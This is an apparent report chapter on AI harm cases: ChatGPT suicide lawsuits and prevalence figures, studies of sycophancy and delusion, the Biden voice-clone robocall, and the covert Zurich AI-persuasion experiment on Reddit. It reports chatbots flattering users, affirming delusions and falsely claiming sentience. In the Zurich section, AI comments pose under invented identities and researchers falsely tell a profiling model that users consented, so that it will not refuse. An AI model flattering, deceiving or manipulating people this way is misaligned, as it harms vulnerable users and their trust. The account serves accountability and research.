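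OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. To the extent that anything had caused it, OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

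The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered in Claims Journal (2025) that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In incident taxonomies, misuse usually means using a system against other people. OpenAI applies the word to a distressed user who kept talking to a product designed for conversation. If courts accept that meaning, a company could reclassify many harms that involve no malfunction as misuse by writing stricter terms of service.

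The claim that the use was unforeseeable is the weakest part of this defence. In an account of its release process published three weeks after the death, OpenAI mentioned testing how its models answer questions about suicide. The argument about causation is stronger, because a hundred referrals to help are evidence that the safeguards worked at least some of the time. But a jury might wonder why the software continued the same conversation after repeated referrals.

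The public databases recorded the death, but one classified articles about the lawsuit inconsistently. The AI Incident Database lists the death as Incident 1192 and includes OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) among the reports. The OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) collects articles about OpenAI's denial. The OECD monitor's software classified one of these articles as an AI incident and another as "complementary information", on the ground that the company disputed ChatGPT's role. A developer's denial can thus affect how the software classifies a report.

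### The lawsuits in December 2026

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted a petition to coordinate eight cases before one judge and added four newer ones. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents Adams's estate, opposed it. The order paused every case until a judge could take over.

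According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight original cases in the petition concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and only two of the eight involve minors. Most of the companion chatbot rules protect children, so they would have done little in the six cases involving adults.

By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt the company from strict product liability and require the families to prove negligence. No trial appears to have decided any of the claims.

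One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose son Mathias died in April 2026, aged 15. He alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into discussions of Stoic philosophy that romanticised death. He counts 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Both words are ordinary in a conversation about Stoicism, so a filter would probably miss them, as with Sewell Setzer's last messages. Mathias died a year after the sycophantic update and two months after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the update can't explain his case, and presumably that model can't either.

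Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that Judge Richard Seeborg had refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over the deaths of Soelberg and his mother.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent.

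These suits may address harm spread over many people better than the families' suits do. A family has to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, but under most state consumer laws, an attorney general can seek penalties for misleading claims without proving what happened to any one customer. Penalties normally go to the state, though, so someone like Brooks still needs his own lawsuit to recover what he lost.

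### What 0.07% means

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives a rare estimate of how many users may be at risk. It estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations contained signs of each of three problems. Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, cited the first rate alongside the chief executive's figure of 800 million weekly users, and The Decoder multiplied all three rates by that figure. OpenAI reported 900 million users in February 2026. The last column uses this number and assumes that the rates had not changed.

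| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, October 2025 | People, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows should not be added together, because one person can show several signs. No later rates appear to be public.

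A doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them ChatGPT users, would on average expect one or two to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, too few to suspect a pattern. Only OpenAI can see all the conversations, and no American law appears to have required it to count the ones that show such signs or publish the result. Incident databases tend to record single events, so hundreds of thousands of these conversations may be recorded as one entry about a company's blog post.

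The estimates could also be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that a detector for rare conditions can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis and the software wrongly flagged another 0.05%, the estimate would be 0.07%, or 560,000 people, when the true number was 160,000. The software will also miss some people, including anyone who hides their symptoms, which lowers the estimate.

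The figures cover people who showed signs of distress, many of whom ChatGPT may have helped, so they don't measure how many people it harmed. But its answers clearly varied in quality. On deliberately difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated tests rated 92% of the new GPT-5 model's answers as acceptable, compared with 27% for the version from that August. Human experts found a smaller improvement, with GPT-5 giving 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, a company that can measure undesired answers and reduce them within weeks will find it hard to argue that they are unavoidable.

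### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for a different kind of harm. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They asked whether a conversation could lead users to believe false things, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They called these effects "disempowerment".

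The researchers used two models to rate the conversations instead of reading through them by hand. The first filtered out conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as routine coding, and the second rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers compared the ratings with human judgments on a smaller set, and used a privacy-preserving tool to summarise groups of similar conversations.

| Severe potential for | Roughly one conversation in |
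|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 6,000 |

Milder forms were much more common, at around one conversation in 50 to 70. In severe cases of distorted belief, Claude often emphatically confirmed a user's theory of persecution or inflated sense of identity. In cases of distorted action, Claude wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and users sent them as written. Some came back to say they regretted it and should have trusted their own intuition.

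Users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. Ratings fell below the average where there was evidence that a user had acted on Claude's words or value judgments, but stayed high where users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. People can regret sending a bad message when the recipient stops speaking to them, but someone who still believes a false theory has no reason to press thumbs-down. These ratings show the mechanism behind the GPT-4o update from the user's side.

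The rates measure potential rather than confirmed harm, since a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards. They come from one company's users, and a Claude model did the rating. They can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures, which count users in a week rather than conversations. But the study suits this kind of harm better than an incident database does, because it starts with ordinary conversations and doesn't depend on victims complaining or reporters finding them.

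### Whether the chatbot is the cause

Sceptics can explain many of these cases without blaming ChatGPT. People who are becoming psychotic or suicidal may turn to a chatbot because they can talk to it at any hour, for as long as they want. They would then appear in OpenAI's figures even if the conversations had no effect on them. People have also long had delusions involving the technology of their time, including radio and television.

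The base rates fit that explanation. Schizophrenia alone affects about 0.3% of people, roughly four times the 0.07% of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The comparison is crude because most people with schizophrenia don't have an acute episode every week, and many may not use ChatGPT. But it means that the 0.07% figure is not evidence of an epidemic. To detect one, researchers would need to know how often similar people became ill without using a chatbot, or at least whether the rate rose when the model became more sycophantic. OpenAI is best placed to check the second, using its records from April 2025.

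In a 2026 study, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The records probably miss cases, because clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots. The researchers also found patients who had used chatbots in helpful ways, for example to learn about their illness.

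*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. About 16% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of theirs, which suggests that they did more than listen passively. Because the study included only people who reported harm, it can't show how often such conversations end badly, or whether these people would have become ill anyway.

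The best evidence that flattery itself changes people comes from experiments. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They then randomly assigned about 2,400 participants to receive sycophantic or more critical answers about personal conflicts. Those who got the flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they trusted the flattering model more. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be due to vulnerable people seeking out flattery. These effects are much less severe than psychosis, however.

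The evidence makes it likely that sycophantic chatbots worsen some people's delusions, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many. That uncertainty matters less to courts than to researchers. A defendant who negligently injures an unusually fragile person normally has to pay for the whole injury, so a plaintiff's bipolar disorder is not in itself a defence. The plaintiff still has to show that they would have fared better without the chatbot's encouragement. A long transcript may help show this, which national statistics can't do.

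### Why health rules mostly do not apply

Health regulators have long dealt with drugs and medical devices that work as designed and still harm patients. But whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. In the United States, a device is a product intended for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product's intended purpose is the one the manufacturer gives in its labels, instructions and promotional material, and the regulation's preamble excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in healthcare.

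The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), ruling that a system for recording the brain's electrical activity was not a medical device because its maker did not intend it for medical use. Under this test, an app sold as a treatment for depression may need clinical evidence before it goes on sale, while a general chatbot can produce the same sentences without it. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

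The test is sensible because without it, regulators might have to approve search engines, diaries and self-help books. But it works poorly when a company knows from its own data that over a million people a week may be discussing suicide with its product, because people who do so need safe answers however the company markets it.

In November 2025, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not authorised any at the time. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said that companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provides information. The agency can still act if a company makes medical claims, but a general chatbot that avoids them is unlikely to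 face FDA action.

Professional licensing laws apply based on what someone does, not how they label a product. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a 2026 suit by parents whose daughter died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. A stranger who drew up such a schedule could face the same accusation, even with a disclaimer.

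Illinois has applied this approach to therapy. Under a law that took effect in August 2025, only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public, including therapy delivered through AI. Those professionals may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The law clearly covers an app that is advertised as an AI therapist, but much less clearly covers ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't offer it as therapy, although users may confide in it as they would in a therapist. A company can respond to the law by removing the word "therapy" from its advertising and leaving the conversations unchanged.

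### A proposal to report flattery as an incident

In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, asking them to handle "sycophantic and delusional outputs" much as they handle cybersecurity incidents. Companies would log the outputs, publish timelines for detecting and responding to them, and notify users who had been exposed to harmful ones. The attorneys general also asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and procedures for recalling a model. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit.

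The proposal treats the output itself as the incident, so a company could log it without anyone having to prove that a particular message caused a breakdown. Proving that is the hardest problem in the lawsuits. The proposal would also have worked for the April 2025 update, which had a start date, an end date and a known group of users. OpenAI could have notified all of them, as companies do after a data breach.

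It would work less well for everyday flattery. Whether a password was stolen is a matter of fact, but people don't agree on when encouragement becomes sycophancy, and even the clinicians in OpenAI's tests often disagreed about what counted as a good answer. Logging each instance separately could produce millions of entries that nobody would read. Regular reports of rates, using a fixed definition and checked by an outside auditor, would be more useful. OpenAI's October figures come close to this, except that the company chose its own definitions, checked its own work and could stop publishing at any time.

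Notifying users could also do harm. Brooks might have welcomed a message from OpenAI explaining that his theory was baseless, since he had asked for one, but someone who believes a technology company is watching him may take such a message as confirmation.

The letter was not binding, and no company appears to have publicly accepted all of its requests. OpenAI had already said in October that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests before releasing a model. This meets part of the letter's request for testing, but doesn't include notifying anyone or reporting incidents to an authority. Two days after the letter's date, President Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI. West Virginia's attorney general, who had helped lead the effort behind the letter, was among the eight who sued OpenAI the following October.

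## The New Hampshire robocall: an attempt to mislead voters

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a phone call that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell them to save their votes for November. One man planned the call to influence voters, whereas OpenAI had not intended ChatGPT's flattery to harm anyone. The voice-cloning software worked as its user wanted, and nobody has shown that the call kept any voters at home.

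### A recording that cost $150

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, reconstructed the scheme from emails, text messages and an interview with him. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, to get people's attention. He emailed it to a street magician he knew at 8.57 on a Saturday morning. The magician used software from the company ElevenLabs to make two versions of the recording, which he sent back by 10.13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

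The message told people that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump. It ended, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." In fact, people could vote in both elections.

Kramer also faked the caller ID. He chose the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, because people are more likely to answer a local call. Biden's name was not on the ballot because New Hampshire had scheduled its primary earlier than his party's rules allowed. Sullivan was helping to run a campaign to write his name in, so the call discouraging people from voting in the primary seemed to come from someone who wanted them to vote in it.

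Voice Broadcasting, which sells automated calls, used equipment from its affiliate Life Corporation to place 9,581 calls, by the FCC's count, in about an hour. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit put the number at 13,235.

Kramer had told the magician that the false number made the call impossible to trace. But an industry group that investigates illegal robocalls traced many of the calls to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put them on the public network. Lingo named Life as its customer, and Life named Voice Broadcasting and Kramer. The magician told his story to the press on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. Kramer had done other work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but both Kramer and the Phillips campaign said the campaign had known nothing about the call.

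### What each legal action punished

Four legal actions followed, and most of the penalties were for how the calls were made, not for misleading voters.

| Action | Conduct at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC fine on Kramer | False caller ID, used with intent to defraud or cause harm | $6 million, which he had refused to pay as of December 2025 |
| FCC case against Lingo | Vouching for a caller's number without checking it | $1 million settlement |
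| New Hampshire prosecution | Voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 counts |
| Civil suit against Kramer | Calling without consent, hiding the sender, misrepresenting the call's origin, and voter intimidation | $22,500 in damages, which he said he would not pay |

On 8 February 2024, the FCC also ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts automated calls. JD Supra points out that the ruling only applied the existing restrictions to these voices, so it was narrower than the FCC's (2024) announcement that it made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. A company can still use an AI voice to call people who have agreed to it.

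The 1991 law probably covered the New Hampshire calls without the ruling, because it applies to any "artificial or prerecorded voice" and Kramer's message was a recording. A recording of a human impressionist reading the same script would also have been covered. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations. The law's consent rule applies whether or not a message is true, so an accurate reminder to vote could break it too.

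The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. The agency states that a violation does not depend on the content of the call. It used the deception of voters as evidence of Kramer's intent and as a reason to increase the penalty. It started from $1,000 per call, doubled that because his conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful, and multiplied by the 3,000 calls it had verified. Common-law fraud requires a victim who acted on the lie, but this law requires only the intent to defraud, so the FCC didn't have to find a voter who had believed the message. The FCC could not have fined Kramer under this law if he had displayed his own number, whatever the message said.

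Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that Kramer had refused to pay. The FCC can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which can sue to collect it.

Lingo did pay $1 million, and it agreed to check its customers more thoroughly. American carriers must attach a digital signature to calls, showing how confident they are that the caller has the right to use the number displayed. Lingo had given Kramer's calls the highest rating without verifying any link between its customer and Sullivan's number. In these proceedings, the FCC took no action against ElevenLabs, which suspended the account behind the recording and later stopped users from cloning some politicians' voices.

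The criminal case was the most direct attempt to punish Kramer for misleading voters. Prosecutors alleged that the message suggested people who voted in the primary could not vote in November (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer told the jury he had meant the calls as a warning about AI (NHPR, 2025, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*). The defence also argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party had not approved it. It said Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not entered the primary. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate.

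Juries don't explain their verdicts, so we can't know which argument persuaded this one, but the script was ambiguous. "Save your vote" could be a false claim that each person has only one vote to use, or bad tactical advice, which politicians are free to give. The caller's identity was false on either reading, and phone records could prove it. This helps explain why laws about who is calling were easier to apply than laws about misleading voters.

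### The voters' lawsuit

Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that encourages people to vote, sued Kramer and the companies that carried his calls. Kramer never responded, so in November 2025 the court entered a default judgment, which treats the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

In its *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire calculated each voter's damages as $500 under the federal telephone law, $1,000 under a state law requiring recorded political messages to identify their sender, and $1,000 under another that forbids misrepresenting the origin of a political call. It tripled the $2,500 total because Kramer had acted knowingly.

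The judgment also found that Kramer had broken the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which makes it illegal to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters, or attempt to do so. This finding is the main exception to the pattern because it was about what the message would do to voters. The court considered it a threat to suggest that a vote in the primary could weaken or cancel a vote in November. But none of the damages came from this claim, nobody appeared in court for Kramer, and the court assumed without deciding that private citizens can enforce this part of the Act.

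The League of Women Voters called the ruling a "critical precedent", but it was a default judgment, which makes it a weak one. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), which opposed the suit, argued that the suit misused a law against racist political violence to attack political expression. That seems too dismissive, since a threat can frighten people without being violent. But treating every misleading claim about the consequences of voting as intimidation is risky, because campaigns constantly warn that voting the wrong way will help the other side.

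The companies fought the case for longer. According to the National Law Review, Voice Broadcasting and Life argued that they had not "initiated" the calls and that political calls to landlines don't need consent. The court let the claims proceed, and the two companies then settled. They accepted that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", the League of Women Voters reported, and agreed to a plan to prevent similar calls. The judgment against Kramer includes a nationwide ban on using altered recordings of people in election robocalls without their consent, but the ban applies only to him.

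### Who was harmed

The three voters who sued had all realised that the call was fake, and all of them voted. Voice Broadcasting and Life therefore argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury and that the call was "at most" misinformation. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire answered that an attempt to suppress votes was unlawful even if it was "clumsy and unsuccessful", and that receiving an illegal robocall is enough of an injury to sue under the telephone law.

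The League said the calls had interfered with its work because its staff had to spend time correcting the false information. A magistrate judge had concluded that this did not give the League the right to seek an order against future calls. The district judge disagreed but described the question as a "close and difficult call".

Sullivan suffered the clearest injury, although the call was not meant to mislead her. Strangers began ringing her at about 6.17 that evening, and she left a dinner to deal with the calls. She spent the rest of the night and all of the next day trying to correct the message. The FCC counted the unwanted calls to her as a separate harm.

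Showing an effect on turnout would be much harder. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, almost 55,000 votes ahead of Phillips, so the calls could not have changed the winner even if every recipient had stayed at home. They could still have kept some people from voting. Official records show who voted, so researchers could try to find out by comparing turnout among the people Kramer's contractors called with turnout among others on his list who never got a call.

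Even that comparison might miss a real effect. Suppose the list held 25,000 people, about 9,600 of them received the call, and roughly half of each group would normally vote. If the call lowered turnout by one percentage point, about 96 votes would be lost, but researchers could not reliably detect the effect because chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size between the groups. Field experiments have generally found that recorded calls urging people to vote barely affect turnout, although a president's voice might have a larger effect.

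An effect on trust would be even harder to measure. The FCC wrote that the calls risked weakening public faith in elections, but it did not estimate by how much. Far more people heard about the call in the news than received it, and the coverage may have made some of them more careful and others more cynical. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for a related problem, in which the existence of convincing fakes makes it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

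### Harm to collective judgment

An election is a collective decision, and deception can harm it by changing the result or by giving people reason to doubt a sound result. This harm differs from the sum of what individual voters lose. If a fake call kept enough people at home to change the winner, it would affect everyone in the state, including those who never received it. But if two fake calls kept equal numbers of each side's supporters at home, many people would lose their votes and the result would stay the same.

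Incident schemes handle this kind of harm poorly because they usually focus on identifiable victims. Under CSET's framework, an annotator could name Sullivan or the voters who received the call as the harmed party, but would then record nuisance calls instead of damage to an election. AIID could include the call as a near harm. If no voter was deterred, the call might count only as a hazard under the OECD's definition, unless the attempt itself violated voters' rights.

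The MIT taxonomy has a subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, which describes what Kramer was trying to do. The taxonomy groups the call with the Arup fraud as an act of a malicious user, but doesn't show whether anyone believed the call. The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers systems intended to influence elections, and a general voice-cloning tool would not normally be one of them.

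The laws that worked against Kramer did not require proof of harm to the election. They set a fixed sum for each call, prohibited attempts, or let a public agency act for everyone. This makes enforcement practical, but the penalty depends little on the damage, so a call that changed the result of an election could carry the same penalty as one that every recipient recognised as fake.

A lack of legal powers may also be a common obstacle to stopping such harms. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 AI incidents by whether anyone had stopped the system and, if not, what was missing. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms. In New Hampshire, the calls had ended before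 Sullivan understood what was happening, and the FCC's warning to Lingo came 16 days later. The best chance to stop the calls was before they started, when Lingo could have checked the number.

### State laws on election deepfakes

States have tried to regulate the deception more directly, and by the end of 2025, 28 had passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Some prohibit deceptive fakes of candidates shortly before a vote, while others allow them with a disclosure. Not all of these laws cover phone calls. Texas's 2019 law, one of the first, applied only to video. New Hampshire adopted a disclosure requirement in 2024, after the robocall, but someone who fakes a president's voice to deceive voters is unlikely to disclose it.

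The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that false statements are unprotected. Political speech usually receives the strongest protection, partly because a government that can punish lies about candidates could use that power against its critics.

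California's attempt shows how hard it is to write such a law. In 2024 the state banned the distribution of materially deceptive content about candidates around elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the ban. The law allowed labelled parody, but Kohls objected that a label of the required size would fill his screen. That October, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law but initially left in force the requirement that audio-only messages include a spoken disclosure, the part closest to the robocall. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

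A narrower law that banned only lying about when, where or whether people can vote might survive. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a law would not cover parody or insults, but it would clearly cover a call giving the wrong date for an election. Kramer's script would be harder to prosecute, because the state would again have to prove that "save your vote" was a claim about the rules.

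Federal regulators have mostly relied on older rules. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new ones for AI, saying that its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applies to any technology. The FCC proposed that callers disclose AI-generated voices at the start of a call, and that political advertisements on television and radio include a disclosure if they use AI.

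### Deepfakes in the 2026 midterm campaigns

Some prominent deepfakes in the campaigns for the 2026 midterm elections came openly from politicians. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeating words he had really said to a news outlet. The following month Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, published a deepfake in which his Democratic opponent, Jon Ossoff, appeared to say something he had never said, that he had seen a farm only on Instagram.

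These videos differ from the robocall in legally important ways. They attacked politicians instead of telling people not to vote, and the campaigns published them under their own names. They also appeared online, where the laws on caller ID and consent to automated calls don't apply. A voter who believed the fake Ossoff would have been misled about a candidate, but the laws behind the New Hampshire penalties would offer no remedy.

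## The Zurich experiment on Reddit: manipulation with no measured injury

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum to find out whether AI could change people's minds. Unlike the consultant behind the New Hampshire robocall, they had no stake in what their readers came to believe. Nobody appears to have lost money, suffered an injury or missed a vote because of the comments, so the case tests whether manipulation counts as a harm without an identifiable loss.

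### How the experiment worked

The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta" to show publicly that their view has shifted. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

The researchers described their design in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of their system. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher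 checked the comments for harmful content. The system usually waited about 15 minutes before replying, to seem human.

Many of the comments claimed invented identities or experiences. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' announcement to the forum, lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience. Other counts of the comments are as high as 1,783.

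The researchers started 34 accounts. Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that within two weeks 21 of them had received "shadow bans", which hide an account's posts from everyone else. According to the draft, none of the forum's users ever suggested that the comments came from an AI.

### What the deltas show

| Writer | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
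|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks from these figures, because the researchers did not randomly assign any posts to human writers. Their baseline was the forum's ordinary users, including people who typed one careless line, while each AI comment was the best of 16 candidates. The personalised version still did better than about 98% of experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, which partly addresses this problem.

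More than half of the data is also missing. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped every post that was no longer on the site. If unconvinced posters were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rate for the AI is too high. The missing posts probably don't explain the whole effect. Assuming that the three groups were of similar size, the overall rate would still be nearly 7% if none of the missing posts had produced a delta.

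The comments also mixed arguments with lies, which is a harder problem to get around. Good reasoning or a supposed survivor's experience might have persuaded a poster. The researchers did not randomise the invented identities, so nobody can separate the two effects. A delta also doesn't show how far a view moved or whether the change lasted. Some forum members asked how the researchers knew that the people awarding deltas were human.

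Profiling the posters seems to have achieved very little. The personalised and generic versions differed by roughly two deltas, with about 160 posts in each group. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) describes two large later studies that attributed chatbots' influence to the amount of information they supply, true or false, rather than to tailoring.

Controlled experiments support the direction of the Zurich result but not its size. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters in almost 19,000 conversations and found the AI reliably more persuasive. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the AI's lead at about 5 points, far from the sixfold advantage in the Zurich experiment, although that experiment measured something different.

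The forum was also an unusually easy place to persuade people, since its users had asked to have their views challenged. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. In 40% of cases the chatbot never had an opportunity to mention the subject. These participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the study can't show what happens when people believe they are talking to a human. But it makes the draft's warning about election interference look less urgent.

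### An ethics committee that could only advise

The university's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences reviewed the project in 2024. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told participants nothing during the experiment and later acknowledged breaking the forum's rule on AI comments.

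The researchers were free to ignore the committee's advice because its assessments are not legally binding. They wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the experiment, but that approval means little because the committee cannot reject a study, as The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reported.

Switzerland's Human Research Act requires an ethics committee to authorise research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. It does not require authorisation for experiments on people's opinions.

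The moderators also allege that after the review, the researchers switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones, without consulting it again. The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably added this to stop the model from refusing.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise and prevent publication. The committee's chair replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that the committee would coordinate with online communities before such experiments in future. The committee had no legal power to stop publication, and the university considered the risks "minimal" and the findings too important to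 suppress.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. By 30 April public anger had led the researchers to decide not to publish, which the moderators' complaint had failed to do in over a month. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

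The decision had a limited effect because copies of the draft were already circulating and Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments. Its main effect was to prevent other scientists from checking the result properly.

### Where the AI schemes put it

The AI Incident Database lists the experiment as *Incident 1043* and gives the forum's users as the harmed party, but it doesn't identify any loss. Software classified the case under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, the same category as the Arup fraud. Like the robocall, the experiment would probably count as an incident under the OECD's definition only if it violated people's legal rights.

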